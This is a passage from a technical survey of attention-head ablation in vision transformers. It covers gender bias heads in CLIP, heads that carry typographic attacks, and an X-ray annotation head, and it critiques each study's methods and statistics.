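Averaging out the gender heads lowered V by 5% and raised accuracy by 0.42 percentage points on average. The change was much larger for doctors, and nearly all of it was due to one head.

| Heads averaged out | Male doctors labelled "doctor" | Male doctors labelled "nurse" | Female doctors labelled "doctor" | Female doctors labelled "nurse" | V |
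|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 39.4% | 13.4% | 78.2% | 0.399 |
| L23H4 | 38.3% | 37.8% | 26.3% | 60.9% | 0.237 |
| All four | 38.3% | 36.7% | 29.6% | 55.3% | 0.212 |

Removing L23H4 nearly doubled the number of female doctors CLIP labelled correctly, from 24 to 47, and hardly changed the results for male doctors. The same head accounted for about 90% of the fall in V for craftsmen. CLIP had mistaken 38.6% of the female craftsmen for sellers, compared with 14.2% of the male craftsmen.

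The edit raised accuracy by 7.6 points for doctors and 5.7 for soldiers but lowered it by 5.4 for nurses. Of the 19 occupations with significant gender differences, 11 improved, seven got worse and one stayed the same. If a head pushes women towards "nurse", it causes errors on female doctors but helps with female nurses, which explains the fall for nurses.

For this reason, the auditors present mean ablation as a diagnostic tool and not a way to debias the model. It confirms that a head carries gender information that affects CLIP's answers, but removing the head redistributes the errors and can even reverse a bias. Before ablation, CLIP recognised 41.5% of male craftsmen and 31.6% of female ones. After all four heads were ablated, it recognised 38.6% of the men and 41.1% of the women.

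Averaging out the three age heads had almost no effect. The largest age difference was among guards, where CLIP recognised 89.3% of young people but only 44.8% of older ones. The intervention left the figure for older guards unchanged and slightly raised V. There were only 29 older guards, so a single person changes that figure by 3.4 points. The auditors suggest that CLIP spreads age information over many heads, but acknowledge that their ranking may have missed the right ones. Removing the three age heads also lowered gender V by 0.015, mostly because of L23H4, which is also on the age list.

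### Thresholds tuned on the evaluation metric

The auditors chose the two thresholds by trying 2,400 combinations. For each, they averaged out the selected heads and recorded V and accuracy, then kept the combination with the lowest V among those that did not reduce accuracy. They used the same images and metric for this choice as for the final results, which could make the edit look better than it is.

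They acknowledge this circularity and offer three replies. First, the search determined only the thresholds, and the heads' similarity scores did not depend on the ablation. Second, ablating random heads from the same layers did not lower V. Third, TEXTSPAN's descriptions and the changes within individual occupations support the same conclusion.

The second reply is weaker than it appears, because it compares the best of many selected sets with the average of ten random ones. Even so, the search probably does not explain the fall in gender V. The random sets had a standard deviation of 0.002, so if such sets follow a normal distribution, the best of 2,400 would be about 0.007 below their average, much less than the observed 0.019. The gain in accuracy is less certain, because the search rejected every combination that lowered accuracy, while the random sets were not filtered this way. Choosing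 the thresholds on half of the photographs and testing them on the other half would largely remove the problem.

### The same head in Locate-Then-Correct

Yeo and colleagues found the same head with a different search. They counted votes on right and wrong answers about occupations, and the top spurious head in OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 was L23H4. Their scores use only the text vectors of occupations, so no word for gender influenced the choice. TEXTSPAN's top five sentences for this head include "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man". Madasu and colleagues label it "People". They label L23H4 "Objects" in OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which has the same architecture but different training data, so the number identifies the same head only in copies of the same trained model.

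The gender experiment used GenderBias-VL, a collection of generated images of men and women in 177 occupations. Yeo and colleagues paired each occupation with one that US labour statistics associate with the opposite gender, such as "pilot" with "flight attendant". They used 25 occupations to locate the heads, with the ten most biased as the conflicting group, and tested the edit on the other 152. CLIP predicted the person's gender with 99% accuracy, so the method worked equally well without gender labels.

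They measure bias as the absolute difference in accuracy between men and women, averaged over occupations, so lower values are better. In each cell of the table, the first number covers the ten occupations with the largest differences in the unedited model, and the second covers all occupations.

| Edit | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 / 16.3 | 54.7 / 12.9 | 67.7 / 15.2 |
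| Roboshot | 65.2 / 18.3 | 52.6 / 14.0 | 65.1 / 16.4 |
| TEXTSPAN heads removed | 42.2 / 11.0 | 42.7 / 10.2 | 57.8 / 12.7 |
| Ortho-Cali | 36.2 / 10.2 | 29.7 / 9.2 | 32.5 / 9.4 |
| Gender heads averaged out | 43.9 / 10.9 | 43.7 / 10.7 | 59.5 / 12.4 |
| Class heads strengthened | 18.2 / 10.7 | 24.8 / 10.3 | 30.3 / 10.6 |
| Both | 10.0 / 9.4 | 18.0 / 9.8 | 27.4 / 10.1 |
| Both, on random heads | 30.5 / 12.2 | 35.3 / 14.6 | 33.4 / 15.0 |

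The full edit reduced the gap in the ten worst occupations by 60 to 86%, but editing random heads (last row) also reduced it by 35 to 59%, more than averaging out the located gender heads did. Part of the reason may be that these ten occupations started with the largest gaps, so almost any edit that disturbs the predictions is likely to shrink them. Across all occupations, where this selection is not a problem, the full edit reduced the gap by 24 to 42%, while random edits reduced it noticeably only in the ViT-B/16. Ortho-Cali did slightly better than the full edit in the two larger models.

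As on Waterbirds, strengthening the class heads contributed more than removing the spurious ones. For occupations, the class heads respond mainly to equipment and workplaces, such as desks, laptops and laundries. In ViT-L/14, one of these heads is L22H2, which was the main background head on Waterbirds. Background information is relevant here because a setting such as a hospital ward is reasonable evidence that someone works in medicine, but it is spurious on Waterbirds because a bird's species should not be inferred from the presence of a lake.

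Yeo and colleagues also tested retrieval, in which CLIP ranks images by how well they match a text. They measured bias with MaxSkew:

$$\mathrm{MaxSkew@}k = \max_{g} \log \frac{r_{g,k}}{1/|G|}$$

Here $r_{g,k}$ is the share of the top $k$ images that show group $g$, and $|G|$ is the number of groups. If 80% of the top images show men, the skew is $\log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47$. Papers usually multiply the skew by 100, which gives 47 in this example. A balanced result scores 0. For the top ten images on GenderBias-VL, the full edit lowered the ViT-L/14's average skew over all occupations from 27.1 to 21.4.

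For FairFace, a collection of face photographs, the researchers reused the gender heads from GenderBias-VL and searched for "a photo of a [concept] person" with ten words such as "evil", "smart" and "criminal". These searches have no correct class, so they only averaged out the gender heads. The skew among the top 1,000 images fell from 31.3 to 16.8 in the ViT-B/16, from 30.1 to 26.2 in the ViT-L/14 and from 13.3 to 12.0 in the ViT-H/14. For the ViT-L/14, this means one gender's share of the images fell from roughly 68% to 65%. Removing heads chosen by hand from TEXTSPAN's lists gave exactly the same results in the two smaller models.

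### Diagnosis or remedy

The auditors warn against using ablation to debias a model, while Yeo and colleagues present their edit as a correction. Much of this difference comes from what each team did and measured. The audit only removed heads, while the case for using the edit as a correction depends mostly on also strengthening the class heads. In the ViT-L/14, removing the gender heads alone lowered the average gap on GenderBias-VL by 17%, from 12.9 to 10.7 points, a modest effect like the audit's.

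The metrics also differ. An accuracy gap counts only correct answers, whereas Cramér's V also registers differences in the kinds of mistake. Applying the accuracy gap to the audit's own figures makes its edit look much more successful:

| Occupation | Accuracy gap before | Accuracy gap after | Reduction in gap | Reduction in V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 23.8 points | 8.7 points | 63% | 47% |
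| Craftsman | 9.9 points | 2.5 points | 75% | 21% |

The remaining gap for craftsmen favours women, but the measure doesn't show this reversal because it ignores sign. It also can't detect a loss in accuracy that is equal for both genders, such as an edit that made CLIP worse at recognising male and female nurses by the same amount. The auditors noticed the loss in accuracy for nurses because they also reported accuracy.

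The number of classes also matters. If the only choices are "pilot" and "flight attendant", changing a wrong prediction always corrects it, but with FACET's 42 occupations, the new prediction can also be wrong.

Photographs of men and women at work can differ in more than gender. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) changed features unrelated to gender, for example by shifting colours or masking objects at random, and found that even small changes affected the models' measured gender bias. In FACET, some of the difference between male and female doctors may therefore come from clothing or setting. Using generated images of both genders in the same occupation can reduce such differences, but these images are less like the photographs people would use CLIP on.

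These differences explain most of the disagreement about how well editing works. The auditors' objection still applies, because neither the accuracy gap nor MaxSkew shows whether an edit has shifted errors from one occupation to another. Running the full Locate-Then-Correct edit on FACET and reporting accuracy for each gender and occupation would test whether strengthening the class heads prevents that shift.

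### Consistent heads, accuracy and bias

Madasu and colleagues studied whether the heads with the clearest roles also contribute to social bias. In six CLIP models, they set the attention weights to zero in every head with the maximum Concept Consistency Score of 5, which means that all five top sentences fit one concept. They measured accuracy on several datasets, including CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and the skew in the top 900 FairFace images for 104 occupations.

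| Model | Heads disabled | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Gender skew | Race skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 8 | 65.1% → 56.1% | 41.2 → 41.1 | 61.8 → 60.5 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 11 | 55.0% → 53.1% | 21.4 → 21.0 | 49.2 → 48.3 |
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 10 | 68.2% → 51.7% | 40.2 → 38.2 | 64.6 → 55.6 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 13 | 76.9% → 65.6% | 43.6 → 43.1 | 59.2 → 56.7 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 16 | 78.3% → 75.7% | 34.7 → 32.2 | 59.3 → 59.8 |
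| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 21 | 83.4% → 80.1% | 43.0 → 39.2 | 61.9 → 55.6 |

The evidence on accuracy is fairly strong. Disabling the same number of other heads, chosen at random and averaged over five draws, reduced accuracy much less than disabling the consistent heads did, although the difference was smaller in the larger models. Disabling the consistent heads also cut the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 from 49.9% to 25.5% on ImageNet-A, a set of unusual photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong.

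The evidence on bias is weaker. On FairFace, skew fell in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but gender skew never fell by more than four points. On SocialCounterfactuals, a second dataset, gender skew for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 fell from 4.05 to 1.22. That is a large relative drop, but the retrieved images were nearly balanced even at 4.05, with about 52% showing one gender.

In the version published at EMNLP 2025, Madasu and colleagues say they prove that these heads learn spurious correlations that amplify social biases. But their bias tests do not compare disabling these heads with disabling random ones. Disabling heads can lower skew by making CLIP worse at matching faces to occupations, since a model that ranked a balanced set of faces at random would have almost no skew. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 fits this explanation because it had the largest loss on CIFAR-100 and the largest fall in race skew. The OpenCLIP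 ViT-B/16 fits less well because it lost 11 points of accuracy while its gender skew hardly changed.

The researchers describe a paradox in which the same heads support performance and carry bias, but this may be true only of the group and not of any single head. Of the 21 heads they disabled in the OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, only L23H4 is labelled "People". Most of the others have labels such as colours, places, letters or animals, and disabling them could account for much of the lost accuracy. The audit supports this interpretation, since averaging out L23H4 and three other heads slightly raised accuracy on FACET.

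### Prototypes and finer units

*Debiasing CLIP with Neural Interventions*, presented at the information retrieval conference ECIR in 2026, describes another way to replace a head's output. The method uses labelled inputs to find "expert" heads that encode demographic information. When CLIP processes a new image, the method replaces these heads' activations at the class token with either a demographic prototype (a representative activation for a group) or zeros. The abstract reports significant reductions in gender and ethnicity bias in both retrieval and zero-shot classification, with no loss of performance, but gives no figures.

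Replacing a head's output with any fixed vector removes the difference the head makes between men and women, but the choice of vector affects which errors CLIP makes. Suppose a head changes the margin for "doctor" over "nurse" by +0.2 for men and −0.4 for women. A male prototype would give everyone +0.2, a female prototype −0.4, zeros 0, and an average over equal numbers of men and women −0.1. With the male prototype, CLIP would recognise more doctors of both genders than with the other vectors, but it would also mistake more nurses for doctors. Average accuracy could hide this shift in errors between the two occupations.

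Another option is to edit a smaller unit than a head. An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, trained sparse autoencoders on the final layer of CLIP's image and text encoders. They needed demographic labels to choose features but not to train the autoencoders. A feature qualified for a group if it was active on at least 90% of that group's examples and on less than 90% of every other group's. For each group, they took the qualifying feature with the highest average activation and usually set it to zero. They then blended the reconstructed vector with the original to keep information the autoencoder had lost.

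In OpenAI's ViT-L/14 for 336-pixel images, editing the image encoder in this way lowered gender skew for occupations among the top 1,000 FairFace images from 31.5 to 20.4. In the ViT-B/16, editing only the text encoder lowered the skew from 33.5 to 16.2, while editing the image encoder lowered it to 21.5. Much of the skew can therefore be reduced without changing any image head. An and colleagues used different texts from the other FairFace studies, so their figures do not show that features are better units than heads. Features may still work better than heads for age if CLIP spreads age information as widely as the auditors suspect.

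## Heads that read text in the image

CLIP recognises written words as well as objects. If someone writes "Goose" across a photograph of a cat, CLIP may classify the image as a goose. Researchers call this a typographic attack. An experimenter who adds the word knows which patches contain it, and can look for the heads responsible by checking which ones attend to those patches.

In CLIP, removing heads found with the help of such attention scores restored most of the accuracy lost when the words were added. In chest X-ray classifiers, removing a head that attends to the labels stamped in the corner had no more effect on the images where it does so than on other images.

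### Where words enter CLIP's summary

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, first tested at which layer the class token starts to carry information about the written word. They took photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and wrote the name of a wrong class at a random place on each. At every layer they trained two linear probes, simple classifiers that test what a linear map can extract from a vector. One predicted the object and the other predicted the word.

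In five OpenCLIP models, the object probe improved gradually across layers. The word probe did badly throughout the first half of the network, then improved abruptly and passed 99% accuracy by the last layer. Attention blocks generally raised the accuracy of both probes, while MLP blocks tended to lower it, so Hufe and colleagues searched only the attention heads.

They scored each head by the share of its attention to patches that falls on writing:

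$$T^{l,h} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_t^{l,h}(x)}{\sum_{t=1}^{N} A_t^{l,h}(x)}$$

Here $A_t^{l,h}(x)$ is the weight the class token gives to patch $t$ of image $x$ in that head, and $D$ is a set of 10,000 photographs with words added along the bottom edge. The score leaves out the weight the class token gives to itself, so a head with 90% of its weight on the class token, 8% on writing and 2% on other patches scores 0.8, even though it takes little from the image. In the Base model, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all in the second half of the network. The word probe began its steep rise just after those heads.

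### Choosing heads by their effect

In Dyslexify, the attention score only sets the order in which the procedure tries the heads:

1. Rank all heads by $T$.
2. Remove the next head together with those already chosen, and measure accuracy on ordinary photographs and on photographs with misleading words.
3. If accuracy on the misleading photographs does not rise, skip the head.
4. If it rises, and accuracy on ordinary photographs is still within one percentage point of the original, keep the head on the list.
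5. Stop when the loss on ordinary photographs reaches one point, or when ten heads in a row have failed to help.

Hufe and colleagues remove a head by setting its output at the class token to zero and leaving its output at the patches unchanged. That head can then no longer add information about the word to the class token. Later layers respond to the altered class token, whereas the Waterbirds edits changed only direct contributions.

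The next table shows the results. The last column is for a simple alternative that uses a text detector to find the words, then blurs them before CLIP processes the image.

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy with misleading words, before | After | Change on ordinary photographs | Change in word recognition | Accuracy with the words blurred instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 8 | 46.9% | 66.8% | +0.6 points | −30.5 points | 68.5% |
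| ViT-L/14 | 29 | 51.9% | 72.2% | −0.2 | −30.3 | 75.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | 24 | 54.1% | 75.3% | −0.3 | −12.2 | 80.0% |
| ViT-g/14 | 29 | 46.7% | 68.8% | −0.7 | −13.7 | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 26 | 61.9% | 78.6% | −0.3 | −20.4 | 80.8% |

The edit recovered 60 to 73% of the accuracy lost to the words. It also worked on photographs of real objects with handwritten notes stuck to them. On one such set, the ViT-B/16's accuracy rose from 54% to 85%, almost exactly what the COAR edit achieved on real text. The ViT-L/14 gained only ten points on that set.

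Word recognition suffers because the edit removes the model's ability to read as well as the vulnerability. Hufe and colleagues advise against using the edited models where text matters. Blurring the text in the image did better on misleading words in every model, by 2 to 11 points, and barely changed accuracy on ordinary photographs. However, blurring requires running a text detector on every image, whereas the heads only have to be removed once.

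According to the paper, the removed heads make up at most 10.1% of any model's total. The paper calculates the totals using 12 heads per layer for every model size, but the larger models have 16. If the search covered all 16 heads per layer in those models, the highest share is 7.6%.

Hufe and colleagues also varied the heads' attention instead of removing the heads. They fixed the share of attention that the class token gives to itself at a value $\alpha$ and rescaled the rest. As they raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, the heads gave less attention to the patches and the misleading words steadily lost influence. This is good evidence that the heads carry information about the words from the patches to the class token.

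L6H5, the highest-scoring head in the Base model, seems to make a similar adjustment by itself. It attends more to patches when an image contains writing. On ordinary photographs, its attention to patches formed two clusters, and the images in the higher cluster contained watermarks or copyright tags.

The method also worked on a medical model. WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP for classifying skin lesions, fell from 84.1% to 62.1% on a melanoma dataset when Hufe and colleagues added misleading text, and recovered to 81.4% after the edit. However, the edit protects only the class token. Systems such as LLaVA pass the patch vectors, which still contain the text, to a language model.

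### Describing a head's output instead of its attention

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) object in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* that attention is a poor guide to what a head outputs. A head may give a large weight to a patch with writing even though the vector it takes from that patch has little to do with the word. They also argue that Dyslexify's ranking becomes noisier as networks get deeper.

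Their method breaks each head's output into sparse features. For every attention block in the last 20% of the network, they train a transcoder, which rewrites the outputs $x_1, \dots, x_H$ of the block's heads as a few active features and uses these to predict what the block adds to the residual stream:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{Concat}(W_1 x_1, \dots, W_H x_H) + b\big), \qquad \hat{o} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b'$$

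Each encoder matrix $W_h$ receives the output of only one head, so every feature belongs to a single head. Training uses unlabelled images and does not change CLIP. Two scores then identify the heads that carry text.

The Clarity Score of a feature is the average cosine similarity, in CLIP's embedding space, between the images that activate it most. A feature for Siamese cats scores high because its images look alike, while a feature for writing scores low because it responds to product labels, book covers and watermarks, which have little else in common. Liu and colleagues average the scores of each head's features and select the heads whose average is more than one standard deviation below the mean for their layer.

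The text attribution score measures which patches drive a feature. Let $a_j$ be the attention weight on position $j$ and $g_j$ the strength with which the value vector there activates the feature. The head's total is $b = \sum_j a_j g_j$, and its derivative with respect to the attention score $s_j$ (before the softmax) is

$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(g_j - b)$$

Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to a patch with writing, where $g = 0.2$, and 40% to a patch showing a cat, where $g = 1.0$. The total is 0.52. The derivative is −0.19 for the writing and +0.19 for the cat, so more attention to the writing would weaken the feature. This head would count as a text head under an attention score, but its attribution score for text would be zero because that score counts only positive derivatives.

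Liu and colleagues suppress the selected heads by moving all of the class token's attention in those heads onto the class token itself, which is the same as setting $\alpha = 1$ in Dyslexify. The table gives accuracy on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs with misleading words. For Dyslexify, it includes both Hufe and colleagues' own results and those from Liu and colleagues' rerun, which used less data.

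| Model | Layers | Unedited | Dyslexify, original | Dyslexify, rerun | Clarity Score | Text attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 12 | 56.4% | 68.3% | 67.9% | 66.1% | 68.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | 24 | 54.6% | 71.0% | 69.3% | 66.2% | 67.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | 32 | 53.4% | 68.3% | 66.1% | 75.2% | 75.6% |
| ViT-g/14 | 40 | 50.2% | 62.0% | 59.9% | 67.2% | 66.0% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 48 | 60.9% | 72.9% | 67.5% | 74.7% | 75.8% |

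The new scores give no advantage in the two smaller models, and Dyslexify does better in the ViT-L/14. In the three deeper models, the new scores beat even Dyslexify's original results by 2 to 7 points. One would expect this pattern if attention became a worse guide with depth.

The largest reported gain, 46.9 points, is for the ViT-H/14 on the photographs with handwritten notes. The comparison with Dyslexify on that set is inexact, because the reported percentages are consistent with 180 test photographs for Dyslexify but 160 for the Clarity Score edit. Even if the edit had failed on all 20 missing photographs, it would lead Dyslexify by at least four points in each of the three deeper models.

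These results do not prove that attention scores cause Dyslexify's weaker performance, because the two methods also differ in which layers they search and when they stop adding heads. A more direct test is to suppress each head alone, rank the heads by the change in accuracy, and see how well a score predicts that ranking. Liu and colleagues did this for their own scores. The rank correlation for the Clarity Score was 0.71 in the ViT-B/16 and 0.40 in the ViT-H/14, so their ranking also gets noisier with depth. A plain gradient score that needs no transcoder did about as well (0.65 and 0.40). They do not report this correlation for raw attention, which they would need to support their criticism of it.

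The heads chosen by Clarity Score beat the best of 20 random sets of heads of the same size in every model, though by only 0.2 points in the largest model. On average, the random sets changed accuracy on misleading images by −5.1 to +7.9 points, depending on the model, and ordinary accuracy fell by 4 to 12 points.

Suppressing heads chosen by Clarity Score lowered ordinary accuracy by one point on average, and by 3.3 points in the ViT-bigG/14. Suppressing a head only when its output at the class token is unusually large reduced the average loss to 0.2 points, but gave somewhat less protection.

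In the ViT-B/16, scrambled letters gave nearly the same ranking of heads as real words (correlation 0.98), so the "text heads" respond to the look of writing, whether or not it is legible. Even a solid rectangle or a blank border produced a ranking that predicted the heads' effects fairly well in that model, so some of these heads may respond to any conspicuous edge.

Liu and colleagues also applied the method to systems that answer questions about pictures. In the image encoder of InternVL3.5, they found features that respond clearly to signs, watermarks and keyboard keys, but zeroing the selected heads changed the number of correct answers by at most three out of 3,166. The chest X-ray study had a similar result and attributed it to redundancy.

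### A head that attends to the corner of an X-ray

Hospital scanners often stamp a code or a patient identifier on an X-ray. If one hospital treats more severe cases, a classifier can improve its score by recognising that hospital's stamp, and it may then fail on X-rays from other hospitals. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) looked for an attention head responsible for this kind of shortcut in a ViT-Base/16 trained on ordinary photographs, in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*.

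They measured how concentrated each of the 144 heads' attention was. On the first X-ray they examined, L8H10 put 34.6% of its attention on one patch in the top-left corner, which contained the annotation "D CLINO". The next most concentrated head reached 12.4%. They then ran 200 X-rays of COVID-19 patients through the network and divided L8H10's average attention in the top-left corner (3 × 3 patches) by its average in the centre (6 × 6 patches), where the lungs are. The ratio was above 2 in 123 images (62%), which they called spurious.

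The paper later describes the head as placing 34.6% of its attention on annotations in 62% of images, but the averages it reports are lower. In the 123 images, a corner patch received 1.64% of the attention on average, or about 15% for all nine corner patches. They would receive 4.6% if attention were spread evenly. The average ratio of 57.5 is high mainly because the lungs received very little attention. Muhumuza and Kalenzi sorted the images by the head's attention and did not label which X-rays have annotations, so some of the other 77 may have them too, perhaps in another corner.

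To test whether the head attends to the writing, they filled the corner with texture that plausibly matched its surroundings (inpainting). Attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on average in the 123 corner-focused images and stayed about the same (0.99) in the others. The head therefore responds to something in the corner that inpainting removes. Local contrast was higher in the corner-focused images, which is consistent with writing but also with other sharp marks.

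Similar heads also appeared in a DeiT-Base and a ViT-Large. L8H10 attended to the corner in 79% of 200 X-rays from a second collection. The ablation experiments used two public classifiers that other developers had fine-tuned on X-rays. The table shows how often zeroing the heads changed the predicted diagnosis.

| Heads zeroed | Classifier | Changed, corner-focused images | Changed, other images | p-value for the difference |
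|---|---|---|---|---|
| L8H10 | Five diagnostic labels | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| L8H10 | Pneumonia or normal | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.435 |
| L8H10, L7H2 and L9H3 | Five diagnostic labels | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

If L8H10 carried the shortcut and nothing replaced it, removing it should have changed more diagnoses in the corner-focused images. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network encodes the annotation in many places, so the signal survives when a few heads are removed. They think the three-head result rules out the alternative, that the signal is weak.

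### What the null result can show

The three-head result does not rule out that alternative. If the classifier does not use what L8H10 writes about the corner, removing the head will have no special effect on corner-focused images, and removing two more heads may not have one either. It is also doubtful that the two additional heads carry information about the annotation. Muhumuza and Kalenzi selected them because their attention was concentrated, but neither head gave more than about 9% of its attention to any patch, and the paper does not report how much they attended to the corner.

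All the evidence that the signal is strong comes from attention weights, but a head's contribution also depends on the value vectors of the patches it attends to. If a corner patch has a weight of 0.35 and its value vector shifts the margin between two diagnoses by 0.1 per unit of weight, it contributes 0.035. A lung patch with a weight of 0.05 and a shift of 2.0 per unit contributes 0.1, almost three times as much.

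In other networks too, a head's attention pattern can be a poor guide to the effect of removing it. *TabPFN*, a transformer for tabular data, has two heads in its first layer with equally concentrated attention, but according to *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), removing one has a large effect and removing the other has almost none. Kadem and Zheng describe a translation model in which some heads with easily understood attention patterns were dispensable, while some with obscure patterns were critical. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) examines a head in a document transcription model that gave 36 to 76% of its visual attention to the text in question. The study removed this head both alone and with 19 others, and warns that the resulting content errors cannot be attributed to it alone.

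Muhumuza and Kalenzi also do not show that the classifiers use the annotations. They report how inpainting changed L8H10's attention, but not whether it changed a diagnosis. In *Dyslexify*, it was clear from the start that CLIP used the text, because adding words lowered its accuracy by 23 to 37 points. The procedure also selected a head only if removing it helped, which would have excluded a head that attended to text without affecting the answer.

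It is also uncertain whether L8H10 does the same thing in the classifiers. Muhumuza and Kalenzi located it in a model that, according to Hugging Face's *vit base patch16 224*, was trained on ImageNet-21k (14 million images) and then on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet. The classifiers' model cards, Hugging Face's *Chest X-ray Image Classifier* and *vit-xray-pneumonia-classification*, both list a version without the second step as the starting point. The head may well work the same way despite these differences. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi fine-tuned all the layers of their own model on 200 X-rays, 121 of the 123 corner-focused images remained corner-focused. But they do not report where L8H10 attends in the classifiers they ablated.

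Finally, the samples are small, so by a standard approximation the three-head result is compatible with anything from 11 points fewer to 7 more changed diagnoses among corner-focused images. Counting changed diagnoses is also a coarse measure, because a head can shift the margin on every image without changing many diagnoses.

### Redundancy and self-repair

Redundancy and self-repair could both hide a head that does matter. Redundant heads carry the same information all the time, whereas in self-repair later components compensate only once an earlier one is missing. Researchers measure self-repair by comparing a head's direct contribution with the drop in the margin when they remove it:

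$$\text{share repaired} = 1 - \frac{\text{drop in margin}}{\text{direct contribution removed}}$$

If a head contributes 0.6 directly and the margin falls by only 0.2, later components have made up two thirds of the loss.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this effect in many late heads of several models. The repair was partial and left a small but noticeable change in the output. Repair occurred even in the last layer, where no further attention or MLP block can respond. The final normalisation could explain this, because removing a large vector changes its scaling factor.

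"Repair" may be a misleading name. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that in language models the compensating component already opposes the head before ablation, and that removing the head only ends this opposition. In the example, a later component would always have subtracted 0.4 in response to the head's 0.6. The head's net effect would then be 0.2 in normal use too, and ablation would have measured it correctly.

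Vision transformers lose little accuracy when most of their parts are removed individually. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) removed single attention and MLP blocks and found that only the first was indispensable. Models trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet were among the least affected, which fits the redundancy across layers described earlier. *SHViT* (2024) removed heads one at a time from two small models and found that most removals barely changed accuracy and one slightly improved it. *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that accuracy stays high with 30 to 50% of the heads removed.

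None of this separates duplicated heads from idle ones, since a network can lose either kind without harm. *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes many heads as "functionally duplicated or inactive" for any given task. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023) gives a better example of duplication. Removing one early head clearly changed its layer's activations but hardly affected the prediction, and a head in the next layer did similar work.

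The best evidence of compensation comes from studies that compare different ways of removing the same parts, such as the study of CLIP neurons described earlier. Kousar and Zia used their shuffled vectors to show that compensation between blocks depends on what the blocks compute, not just on the size of the disturbance. They tested whole blocks, so the result is only indirect evidence about heads.

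Redundancy also varies between models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) looked in models that answer questions about pictures for heads that favour general knowledge over what the picture shows. In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of the answers that changed when a whole group of heads was removed did not change when any one head was removed alone. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head produced 60.3% of the group's effect. For answers that no single removal changed, removing one head still shifted the margin by 0.2 to 1.7. Counting changed diagnoses may therefore miss a redundant head whose removal shifts only the margin.

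### A measurement that would decide

The first step is to compare the classifier's margin on each original X-ray with its margin on the inpainted copy. If the two margins hardly differ, the classifier does not use the annotation, so there is no effect for redundancy to mask.

If they differ, activation patching can test what L8H10 carries. The experimenter inserts the head's output from the original X-ray, at every position, into a run on the inpainted copy, and measures the share $S$ of the difference in margin that this restores. No other head in the inpainted run has information about the annotation, so if L8H10 carries a copy that the classifier can use, inserting it should move the margin towards its original value. In the earlier example of two heads that both detect a lake, restoring either one alone brings back the full signal, even though removing either one alone changes nothing.

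If $S$ were well above zero and removing the head had little effect, that would support Muhumuza and Kalenzi's conclusion. If $S$ were near zero, that would mean the classifier hardly uses the information about the annotation in L8H10's output. $S$ would also be near zero if the head mattered only in combination with others, but then removing it from the original run would have an effect, and the ablations found no effect specific to corner-focused images.

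If L8H10 proves redundant, the next task is to find the heads that back it up. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does this in language models by removing the main heads first and then scoring the rest, because a backup head may have little effect until the heads it replaces are gone. On the X-rays, each head's score should be the change in the margin between the original and the inpainted copy, so that the search does not pick up heads the classifier needs to recognise disease.
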